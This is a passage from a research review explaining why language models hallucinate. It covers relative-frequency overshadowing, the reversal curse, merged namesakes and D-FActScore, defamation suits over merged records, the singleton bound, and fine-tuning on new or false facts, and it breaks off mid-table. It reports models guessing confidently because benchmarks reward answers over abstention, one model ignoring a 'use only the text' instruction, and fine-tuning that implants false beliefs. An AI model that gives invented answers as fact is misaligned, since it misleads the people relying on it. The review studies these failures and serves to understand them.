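R = p(Y<sub>a</sub> | X, b) / p(Y<sub>a</sub> | X, a)

The denominator corrects for models that have not learned the common answer properly either. If the training text contains m common statements for every n rare ones, the relative frequency is P = m/n, and the law is

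R(P) = α log(P / P<sub>c</sub>)

where α and P<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying the relative frequency by a given factor therefore always adds the same amount to the error rate. The researchers derived the law by training models from scratch on strings of random tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They then used it to predict error rates in models fine-tuned (trained further) on ordinary sentences, and the predictions were off by 8% on average.

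This worked example uses figures from the 2024 experiments, in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on questions about where or when invented events took place. In a typical set, the answer was "Dubai" for many events and "Istanbul" for one, and the researchers tested whether the model would say "Dubai" for the Istanbul event too. The table compares the measured rates with a line drawn through the first and last of them. For places, that line is R = 23.2 log<sub>10</sub>(P / 0.062).

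| Relative frequency | Places, measured | Places, by the law | Dates, measured | Dates, by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| 25:1 | 59.4% | 60.4% | 50.4% | 55.6% |
| 50:1 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 58.8% | 63.0% |
| 100:1 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 70.5% | 70.5% |

Each doubling of the ratio adds about 7 percentage points for places. The law fits places closely and dates less well. It can't hold at every ratio, because the line for places passes 100% at about 1,300:1, and real facts can differ in frequency by more than that.

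Many of the displaced answers were still stored in the model's weights. In the 2025 study, the researchers ran each prompt twice, once complete and once without the overshadowed words, and favoured the answers whose probability fell when those words were missing. This raised Llama-2's score on the questions about invented dates from 41.4% to 65.0%. As with steering, the errors this method corrected were probably errors despite knowledge.

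The experiments simplify what happens with real text. The "Dubai" events share only the wording of the question, so the model may simply be learning a stock reply to it. Zhang and colleagues also concede that they cannot accurately count how often competing facts occur in large, messy collections of text.

Their claim about model size is more doubtful. They report that R also rises with the logarithm of the number of weights, so larger models overshadow more. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found instead that, on a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained for longer tended to make fewer errors. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, offer a possible explanation for the difference. They tracked overshadowing during training in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and saw the relative error rate climb to nearly 100%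 and then fall. Early on, training mostly reduces the errors on common statements. Once the model has learned those, the rare statements make up a growing share of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them. Overshadowing began and ended sooner in larger models, so whether they look worse depends on when researchers test them. But Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models to convergence, so timing may not explain the whole disagreement.

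### Reasoning against priors

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether similar competition affects commercial models answering questions about real people. They took the Wikipedia-linked profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names and used textual similarity to find the pairs hardest to tell apart. For each pair, Gemini wrote a short biography that fit both scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

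One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked whether each man had received the prize. A model that answers both questions correctly has the facts it needs to choose Witten.

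One study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search, each with a lower and a higher amount of thinking. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without thinking. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, so they could compare the scientists when given the facts.

In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the setting, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It had answered both wrongly in at most 5.5%. The first range probably overstates what the models knew, because the separate questions need only a yes or a no, and a model that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time.

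Hu and colleagues explain the errors by "priors", meaning how often the model met each pairing in training. In their mathematical model, under certain assumptions,

P(wrong answer | prompt) / P(right answer | prompt) ≳ π(wrong pairing) / π(right pairing)

where π is the frequency of a pairing in the training text. The main assumption is that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the support for the theory has to come from the experiments.

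In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which is evidence against the simpler theory that models favour famous people. The researchers scored each scientist's fame from the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions. Claude with less thinking got 17.4% of those questions wrong, against 34.2% of the others. For GPT-5.2 with more thinking, the figures were 8.2% and 13.5%.

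This comparison alone does not rule out a bias towards fame. Models probably store more information about famous scientists, which makes those scientists easier to eliminate and could hide a bias towards choosing them. A better test uses only the questions for which the model gave the same answer about both candidates, for instance that both had won the prize, since those answers give it no basis for choosing. On these questions, the models picked the more famous scientist between 45% and 50% of the time, which shows no sign of a bias towards fame.

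That leaves associations between a particular person and an attribute, such as a university or a prize. Of the ten questions that every setting got wrong, five were about a scientist's education or institution and three were about an award. An older study, *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024), is consistent with this. It examined 200 errors about facts the model had stored and found no significant link between the type of error and the popularity of the subject. But Hu and colleagues reached their explanation largely by elimination. They could not see the companies' training data, so they never measured how often any of the pairings appeared in it, and they describe their evidence as behavioural, not mechanistic.

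### Facts learned in one direction

Associations also have a direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, which could not have appeared in its earlier training data. One set of facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another put the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each written in 30 wordings that kept the same order. They also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

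After training on statements that put a person's description before their name, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1% of the time. When the training statements put the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. In that last test, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and different training settings did not help. However, models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

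The way models recall facts suggests why they fail at reversed questions. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rewards the model for predicting the mother's name from the son's. It doesn't directly reward the model for adding "Tom Cruise" to the attributes at "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which the reverse question requires. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) likewise traces part of the problem to the training objective. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that training on text in both directions, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not solve the problem, because many facts appear only rarely.

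For real people the evidence is less clear-cut. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. Given those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. The researchers call this result tentative because they did not know what was in the training data and because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information. The second test also used only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, which guaranteed a gap between the two directions.

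Models may fail in different ways on invented facts and real ones. After fine-tuning on invented facts stated in one order, GPT-3 showed no trace of the reverse link, whereas WikiProfile's multiple-choice results suggest that for many real facts the link exists but is hard to use. Ordinary text often states a well-known fact in both orders, which may be enough to create a weak reverse link.

### Wrong dates and numbers

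Models are likely to garble dates, partly because a well-documented person has many of them. For Marie Curie, the early layers may retrieve 1867, 1903, 1911 and 1934, the years of her birth, her two Nobel Prizes and her death. All four fit grammatically after "in", and both 1903 and 1911 fit "won the Nobel Prize in", so only the word "Chemistry" distinguishes them. Dates are also largely arbitrary. A model might reject a wrong profession because it clashes with other things it has learned about a person, but very little about Curie's work makes 1911 more plausible than 1913. Finally, each year is associated with a vast number of events, which makes its link to any one of them less distinctive.

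A common statement about numbers can also interfere with a rarer one that shares its pattern. One of the fine-tuning tasks in the 2025 study of overshadowing combined many rewordings of "8 is less than 11" with a few of "9.8 is greater than 9.11". The digits after the decimal points are also 8 and 11, so a model that followed the common pattern would wrongly put 9.8 below 9.11.

There is little direct evidence on misdating, and some of it suggests that dates are not especially vulnerable. In their 2024 experiments on invented events, Zhang and colleagues tested five models at four relative frequencies. The error rate was lower for dates than for places in all 20 comparisons. For GPT-J at a relative frequency of 100:1, it was 45.9% for dates and 76.0% for places.

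But those events had random years in the future, and the wrong answer was always the stock year from the training set. None of the invented events had a second date that a model could confuse with the right one, as it could confuse the years of Curie's physics and chemistry prizes. The experiment shows that a common year can displace a rare one. To test whether a person's own dates displace each other, researchers would have to compare people with several prominent dates against people with only one.

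## How models merge people and things with similar names

When two people share a name, a model can associate the dates, jobs and crimes of both with the same few tokens. It may then write a biography that mixes true statements about each person and, as a whole, describes neither. This differs from confusing the dates in Marie Curie's life, which all belong to one person.

### One key for several people

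*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) summarises research that treats a model's feed-forward networks as a store of keys and values, where each key is a pattern in the text and its value is the facts associated with that pattern. When a model recalls facts about a person, the name makes up most of the key, since Geva and colleagues found that the attributes collect at the name's last token.

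Two people called Dick Hanley, one a swimmer and the other an American football coach, therefore have much the same key. Wikipedia gives each man his own page with a label in brackets after his name, but an ordinary sentence such as "Hanley died in 1970" has no label. Training on that sentence strengthens the link between the name and the year, regardless of which man it is about.

A model can distinguish the two men named Dick Hanley only by the surrounding text. The vector at a name depends on the words before it, so "the swimmer Dick Hanley" may retrieve different attributes from "the coach Dick Hanley". A description that follows the name cannot change that vector, but the model can still use it to select among the attributes. This is an inference, because the studies of recall used prompts about one subject at a time.

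In *You are grounded!* (2020), Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord gave GPT-2 XL prompts that ended in a first name and recorded the most probable next word. Their experiment illustrates how context determines which person a name refers to.

| First name | After "A new report from CNN says that" | After "A newly published biography of" |
|---|---|---|
| Marco | Rubio, 98.1% | Polo, 68.4% |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu, 78.9% | Franklin, 61.3% |
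| Donald | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% |

The model could associate a name with a very famous bearer in almost any context. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the most probable next word was still "Trump", at 34.1%. Sharing a name with a thing can also affect what a model writes about a person. The model's continuations of "Virginia is a" and "Irma is a" were unusually easy to tell from those for other names, probably because Virginia is also a state and Irma was a hurricane.

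### Famous names and near misses

Full names give a model more information than first names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three commercial models on the names of 995 public figures and on several kinds of control name. The controls included near misses, which were the famous names with one small spelling change, and synthetic names, which were unrelated to the public figures but matched them in region and gender.

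In one test, the researchers gave the model a name and asked whether it knew a real person with exactly that name. In another, the model read a short text about someone with the name, such as one saying the person had joined a community choir. It then had to label the person's occupation, age and country using only the text. The text mentioned none of these, so the right label was "cannot determine".

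| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked a near miss to the famous person | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Claimed to know the bearer of a synthetic name | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Supplied the famous person's occupation when the text used the exact name | 0% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Supplied remembered facts when the text used a near miss | 0% | 0% | about 1% |

The figures in the top row do not necessarily show mergers. The researchers instructed the model to answer no if it did not know the exact name, and then to name any person it did know whose name was very similar. Following these instructions required matching similar names, as a spelling checker does, but not transferring facts from one person to another. The 66% is also not directly comparable with the 5%, because a model that claimed to know a synthetic name was claiming an exact match. Some of those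 claims may be true, since the researchers screened out only well-documented people.

The labelling test produced something closer to a merger. When a text said that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden, Luna labelled her an entertainer. It assigned 359 such unsupported labels to famous names, and 354 of them were true of the famous person. Similar names rarely had this effect, and names that shared only a first name or a surname with the famous person never did. When the text gave conflicting details, such as that the person was a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the three models used remembered facts instead.

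Luna broke the instruction to use only the text, but it may not have mistaken one person for another. A reader of a sentence about Sheryl Crow's garden might also assume it referred to the singer.

### How NameRank scores the wrong person

The risk is different for people who share a name but are not famous, because a model may know little about any of them. Li and Shi's recognition score, NameRank, covers many such people. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people and things, and added a short description, such as a role and an employer, to indicate which bearer of the name they meant. A judging model then looked for at least one specific fact that was true of that person, hard to guess and absent from the question. The score is the share of models that supplied one:

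NameRank = models that state such a fact / 36

A fluent biography of a different person with the same name scores zero, as does an invented biography or the reply "unknown". This keeps wrong-person biographies from inflating the score, but it also hides how common they are. About a third of the roughly 128,000 non-refusal answers failed the check, and these failures include vague answers and pure inventions as well as mergers. A partial merger might pass, because one true fact is enough, even if the answer also includes details from a namesake's life.

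Li and Shi also measured how similar each answer was to a reference biography, using embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. This method takes less compute than using the judging model, but it would have missed many of the failures. The average similarity was 0.88 for answers that passed and 0.80 for those that failed, with a large overlap. The method disagreed most with the judging model on invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. Such a biography can describe the right field of research and still get the person entirely wrong.

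Common names also seem to make people harder to recognise. Li and Shi cite a finding from the benchmark *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that common East Asian surnames roughly halve recognition. Writing Chinese names in Latin letters adds to the problem by giving different names the same spelling, so Li and Shi included the Chinese characters for one group of contest medallists. The benchmark can't be used to measure how often models merge people with the same name, because it filtered out names likely to belong to more than one person.

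### True sentences that describe nobody

Giving a model real pages to work from does not prevent mergers. Chiang and Lee (2024) showed this in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, using models that are now old. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. On average, 4.6 people shared each name. For each name, a search tool retrieved five 100-word Wikipedia passages, which covered about 2.2 of those people. A model then wrote a biography using only those passages and cited them.

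The passages in the model's input kept their page titles, which showed that one came from the swimmer's page and another from the coach's. Llama 2 still gave Dick Hanley the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the coach's year of death, 1970. Another biography merged three men called John Hemming, giving a historian and explorer born in 1935 the second man's school and the third man's physics degree. People sometimes make a similar mistake by joining parts of separate memories, which psychologists call a memory conjunction error.

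Checking one claim at a time misses these errors. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into short claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The Hemming biography scored 100%. Checking citations does not help either, because each sentence may cite a page that supports it.

Chiang and Lee's corrected version, D-FActScore, has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
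2. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same individual.
3. Match each group to the real person whose page fits it best.
4. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

Suppose a text makes n claims in k groups. Let s be the number of claims that any page supports, and let s<sub>i</sub> be the number in group i that the group's own page supports. Then

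FActScore = s / n

D-FActScore = (s<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>k</sub>) / n

Suppose a model writes, "Dick Hanley, born in 1936, was an American swimmer. He died on 16 December 1970." This text makes four claims.

| Claim | Supported by the swimmer's page | Supported by the coach's page |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1936 | Yes | No |
| He was American | Yes | Yes |
| He was a swimmer | Yes | No |
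| He died on 16 December 1970 | No | Yes |

Each claim has a page that supports it, so FActScore is 4/4, or 100%. A reader would take all four claims to be about one man, so they form a single group. The swimmer's page fits this group best because it supports three of the claims and the other page supports two, so D-FActScore is 3/4, or 75%. If the model had made clear that the man who died in 1970 was another Dick Hanley, the claims would form two groups, each supported by its own page, and both scores would be 100%.

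Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. They also counted how many people each text appeared to describe and how many real people its facts came from.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

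The gap between a model's FActScore and its D-FActScore indicates how much it merges people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate short biography for each person, while Llama tended to combine facts about several people into one biography. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied the passages more closely, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at telling the people apart.

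The larger Llama 2 70B did little better than Llama 2 13B, scoring 86.4% against 86.0% on an automatic version of D-FActScore run on all 500 names. The automatic version misses some mergers, since it scored Llama 2 13B at 86.4% on the biographies that the annotators had scored at 78.4%.

Fame did not explain which person a model wrote about. When a biography covered only one of several people in the passages, it covered the one with the most Wikipedia page views 45% to 55% of the time. Hu and colleagues also found no bias towards fame when models chose between two scientists.

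D-FActScore needs a separate page for each person, which most people do not have. It also gives every claim equal weight, so a long and otherwise accurate biography would lose only a few points for one sentence about a namesake's criminal conviction.

### Two lawsuits over merged records

In February 2026 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice over an AI Overview, the generated summary that often appears above Google's search results. He said the summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). It listed offences including sexual assault and internet luring involving a child, and described him as being on the national sex offender registry.

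The convictions apparently belonged to another man, who shared at least MacIsaac's surname. This differs from cases in which a chatbot accuses someone of a crime that is on no one's record. If only the surname matched, their first names should have been enough to tell them apart.

MacIsaac ended the suit with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026. No court therefore decided whether Google was liable for the summary.

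*Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in a US federal court in Maryland in 2023, concerned a similar merger of two people. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, complained that Microsoft's Bing search engine had combined his biography with the record of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Their first names differ only in the order of two letters. In 2024 the judge sent the dispute to arbitration, so this case did not produce a ruling on the merger either.

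Both products summarize pages found by a search. The pages about each man could be accurate, as the Wikipedia passages about the two Hanleys were, and the summary would still be false because it treated two men as one. A reader who followed the links would find real pages that supported each statement, and would catch the error only by noticing that the pages described different people.

### What it takes to tell namesakes apart

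Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested how well newer models tell people apart when given suitable evidence. In their benchmark, models see pairs of names from historical sources on the Mongol world and judge whether both refer to the same person, answering "same", "different" or "ambiguous". Sources in different languages and scripts may spell one person's name very differently, and two different people can both appear as Oghul Qaimish.

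The main comparison used 108 pairs. The researchers gave each pair to five models twice, once with only the names and once with a short description of each person drawn from the sources. The descriptions included details such as dates, family and office, but never stated whether the two were the same person.

In five of the pairs, two different people had the same name. Five models judged each of these pairs. They got none of the 25 decisions right from the names alone, and 24 right with the descriptions. In the remaining case the model answered "ambiguous".

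Chen and Zhang counted "ambiguous" as a failure, so the 0 out of 25 does not mean that the models merged the pair all 25 times. "Ambiguous" was the sensible answer for identical names, since the names alone can't tell their bearers apart. Across all 108 pairs, the four commercial models answered "ambiguous" 65% to 95% of the time when they saw only the names. The fifth model, the small open model Qwen3-8B, never did, so it must have merged all five pairs with identical names.

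Five pairs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 25 decisions are not independent because every model saw the same pairs. The researchers also included only people for whom they had traceable evidence, which made the task easier than telling people apart in web search results. Still, the near-perfect result suggests that current models can usually separate namesakes when the evidence for each person is clearly attached to that person's name.

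Qwen's errors suggest that a shared or similar name can also outweigh such evidence. Qwen judged 94.4% of the 108 pairs correctly from the descriptions alone, but only 88.0% when the researchers put the names back. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but all 13 errors Qwen made with the names present merged two different people. It had judged ten of those pairs correctly without the names. In four of the ten, its explanation noted that the two people differed in details such as role, dates, place or family, but it still answered that they were the same person.

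## Why training produces guesses about facts never learned

Mixed-up namesakes and displaced dates begin with facts the model has learned, but models also often answer questions about facts that never appeared in their training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason why pretraining should produce such answers even if every sentence in the training text were true.

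The argument in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" concerns arbitrary facts, which, like birthdays, follow no rule that a model could learn. The paper's example is a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many posts like this, so a model that predicts text well has to give such sentences a reasonable probability. When the model generates text, it will sometimes produce similar sentences, and most of those that weren't in its training data will be false.

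### The singleton bound

How often this happens depends on how much of what people write is about facts the model has not seen. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. If 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has recorded are the only ones of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

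Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that answer questions and may abstain. Their theorem assumes that:

- every question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely ones, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it;
- the training text contains only correct answers and statements of "I don't know";
- there is only one way to write each answer;
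- the model faces each question as often as it comes up in text of this kind.

Suppose the training text contains N examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The last term, δ, is the model's miscalibration on responses to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives these responses and how often they occur in real text.

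Without δ the theorem would be false, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. If 90% of the text about birthdays gives a date, that model has a δ of 0.9, which is large enough that the bound no longer implies any errors. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, but may not apply after post-training.

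The proof uses the model to classify statements, half of them true and half random false ones. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, apart from small corrections and δ. For a birthday that never appeared in the text, the classifier can do no better than chance, which is a 50% error rate. Twice that is 100%, so nearly every date the model generates for that person will be wrong.

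### An example with 20% of facts seen once

Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday the text gives only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, and if the model is perfectly calibrated, then

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18

The model gives a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The other half of the theorem guarantees that some calibrated model errs at most 20.1% of the time, so the singleton rate is a good estimate of the lowest error rate a calibrated model can have. With less text, the lower bound weakens. It falls to about 8% with 1 million statements, and with 100,000 the corrections exceed 20%, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

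A model may remember the birthdays of all 20 million people, each of which it saw once, and still make errors about people whose birthdays it never saw. The once-seen birthdays serve only to estimate how often people with unseen birthdays come up.

The 20% is also a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements covered 4 million famous people, with 20 statements each, 83% of the people in the text would have their birthday stated only once.

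The wrong birthdays in this example are distortions. The 2023 version of the theorem also covers fabrication, because there the model generates text freely and may describe a lunch that never happened.

Neither version explains invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that an article's title usually appears in many places, such as authors' web pages and publication indexes, and they find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear repeatedly. They mention a model's limited capacity as another possible cause.

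*Innovation* (2026) separates the 2023 theorem's claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from its claim that the error rate is roughly the probability of the facts the model has not seen. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between once-seen facts and errors experimentally. They used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained the models on film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and controlled how often each record was repeated.

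As the share of records that appeared once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records that the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. An error rate below the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem, because the models were also less well calibrated when more records appeared once. A bigram model can only recombine items from its training data, so these errors are conflations, such as a real film paired with another film's director.

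Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, as one would expect if calibration is part of what causes them. The result is also evidence against the common practice of removing all duplicates from training text.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle remove these guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They say hallucinations persist because of how developers score models.

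Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, so it pays to answer only when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

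In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues showed how scoring by accuracy discourages models from abstaining when unsure. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, and abstain if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so the abstaining versions would rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy. The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

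Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid giving wrong ones, because calibration does not identify which answers are wrong. A model that is 75% sure of every answer, and right 75% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing which questions to decline. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25%. Reducing that rate to 5% required withholding 52% of the model's correct answers.

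The arithmetic of the incentive argument is correct, but it applies to a developer who cares only about accuracy scores. It is harder to tell how much real developers care about them. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so OpenAI evidently cared about more than accuracy.

### Training on invented people

Outsiders can't count how often a commercial model's training text states each fact, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer is a guess about a fact that wasn't in the text or a faulty memory of one that was. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on facts about invented people. Because they know exactly what they taught the model, they can distinguish a failure to learn or recall a fact, such as a wrong birthplace for someone in the training set, from an invention, such as a confident birthplace for someone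 outside it.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small model of 44 million weights on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The biographies worded these facts in many ways. The researchers tested the model on each person using wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

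The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how often people came from Shanghai, without connecting any answer to a particular person. Its performance then stopped improving for a period whose length was almost proportional to the number of people. Finally, it began to link individuals to their attributes.

During the standstill, the attention heads learned to fetch information from the person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished this phase, the standstill disappeared.

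The model was also tested on people who were not in its training set. At the end of the first phase, it spread its probability over the possible answers according to how common each one was, which is the best possible prediction about someone it has no information on. Once it began to recall facts about individuals in the training set, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people outside it, though it was less confident about them overall than about the people it had learned.

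This goes further than the singleton bound. In the theorem, a calibrated model may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, in which case it would give a wrong date, and a different one if asked again. Zucchet and colleagues' model gave higher probability to particular wrong answers, so it would tend to repeat them, which would make these guesses look more like knowledge.

The model had little alternative to guessing, because every biography in its training text gave all six attributes and none listed a birthplace as unknown. The experiment therefore shows that confident guessing can develop alongside recall, but not that it would if the text also contained examples of abstention.

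### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often fine-tune a model on questions and answers that include some facts the model has never learned. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that this made models more likely to get other facts wrong, including facts they had known before. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that errors can fall at first and rise later. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later studies that found long answers also contained more errors after such training.

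Zucchet and colleagues saw a severe form of this in their small model. When they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped only partly. The attention patterns barely changed, so the researchers attribute the damage to the feed-forward networks.

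In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt the 2024 experiment to find the cause. They asked a model each question 20 times, with different worked examples, and kept only the questions it always answered correctly (known) or never did (unknown). They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on known facts left out of the fine-tuning. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

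The table gives results for Qwen 2.5, an openly released model, in its version with 1.5 billion weights.

| Fine-tuning | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only, known and unknown facts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only, known and unknown facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | none taught | 95.8% |

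In the first row, accuracy on the other known facts reached 93% before the model began to learn the new ones, then dropped by about 15 percentage points. Fine-tuning on known facts caused no such drop, so the harm came from learning new facts. A training method that penalised the model for drifting from its earlier predictions cut the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

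To find out why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some of the places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names cost the model 39 points of accuracy on real places, and the codes cost it at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names that were partly code:

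| Type of name | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model's memory as a store of keys and values. If the model learns that a new place is in Greece, the score of "Greece" for an old place changes by

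Δs = η · a · ρ

where η is the size of the training step, a depends on the answers involved, and ρ measures how much the model's vectors for the two places overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece as well, while a random code has too little in common with Milan to do so. This resembles the trouble with namesakes, except that here the similarity does its damage during training.

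Kaplan and colleagues argue that their result counts against a popular alternative, John Schulman's 2023 proposal that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. If that were the full explanation, random codes should do as much harm as realistic names. But the researchers measured errors only on facts the model had known well. Schulman's proposal mainly concerns questions whose answers the model never knew, and random codes might teach it to guess on those as effectively as realistic names do.

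The experiment also doesn't show whether the model lost the old facts or only became worse at recalling them. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts may still be in the weights. So a wrong answer about Milan after fine-tuning could be an error from ignorance or an error despite knowledge.

### Confident documents about false things

Fine-tuning a model on falsehoods can also affect how it treats unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured this in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They made 25 versions, each fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic documents that presented one false statement as true. Many statements in their collection are about real things, such as the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, while others introduce a nonexistent effect or theorem.

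They then gave the models names and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word after "It is". The names included those of 24 invented things the models had never seen, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, each paired with a real thing of the same type. The separation score is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model doesn't distinguish between them.

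| Model | "Real" for real things | "Real" for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
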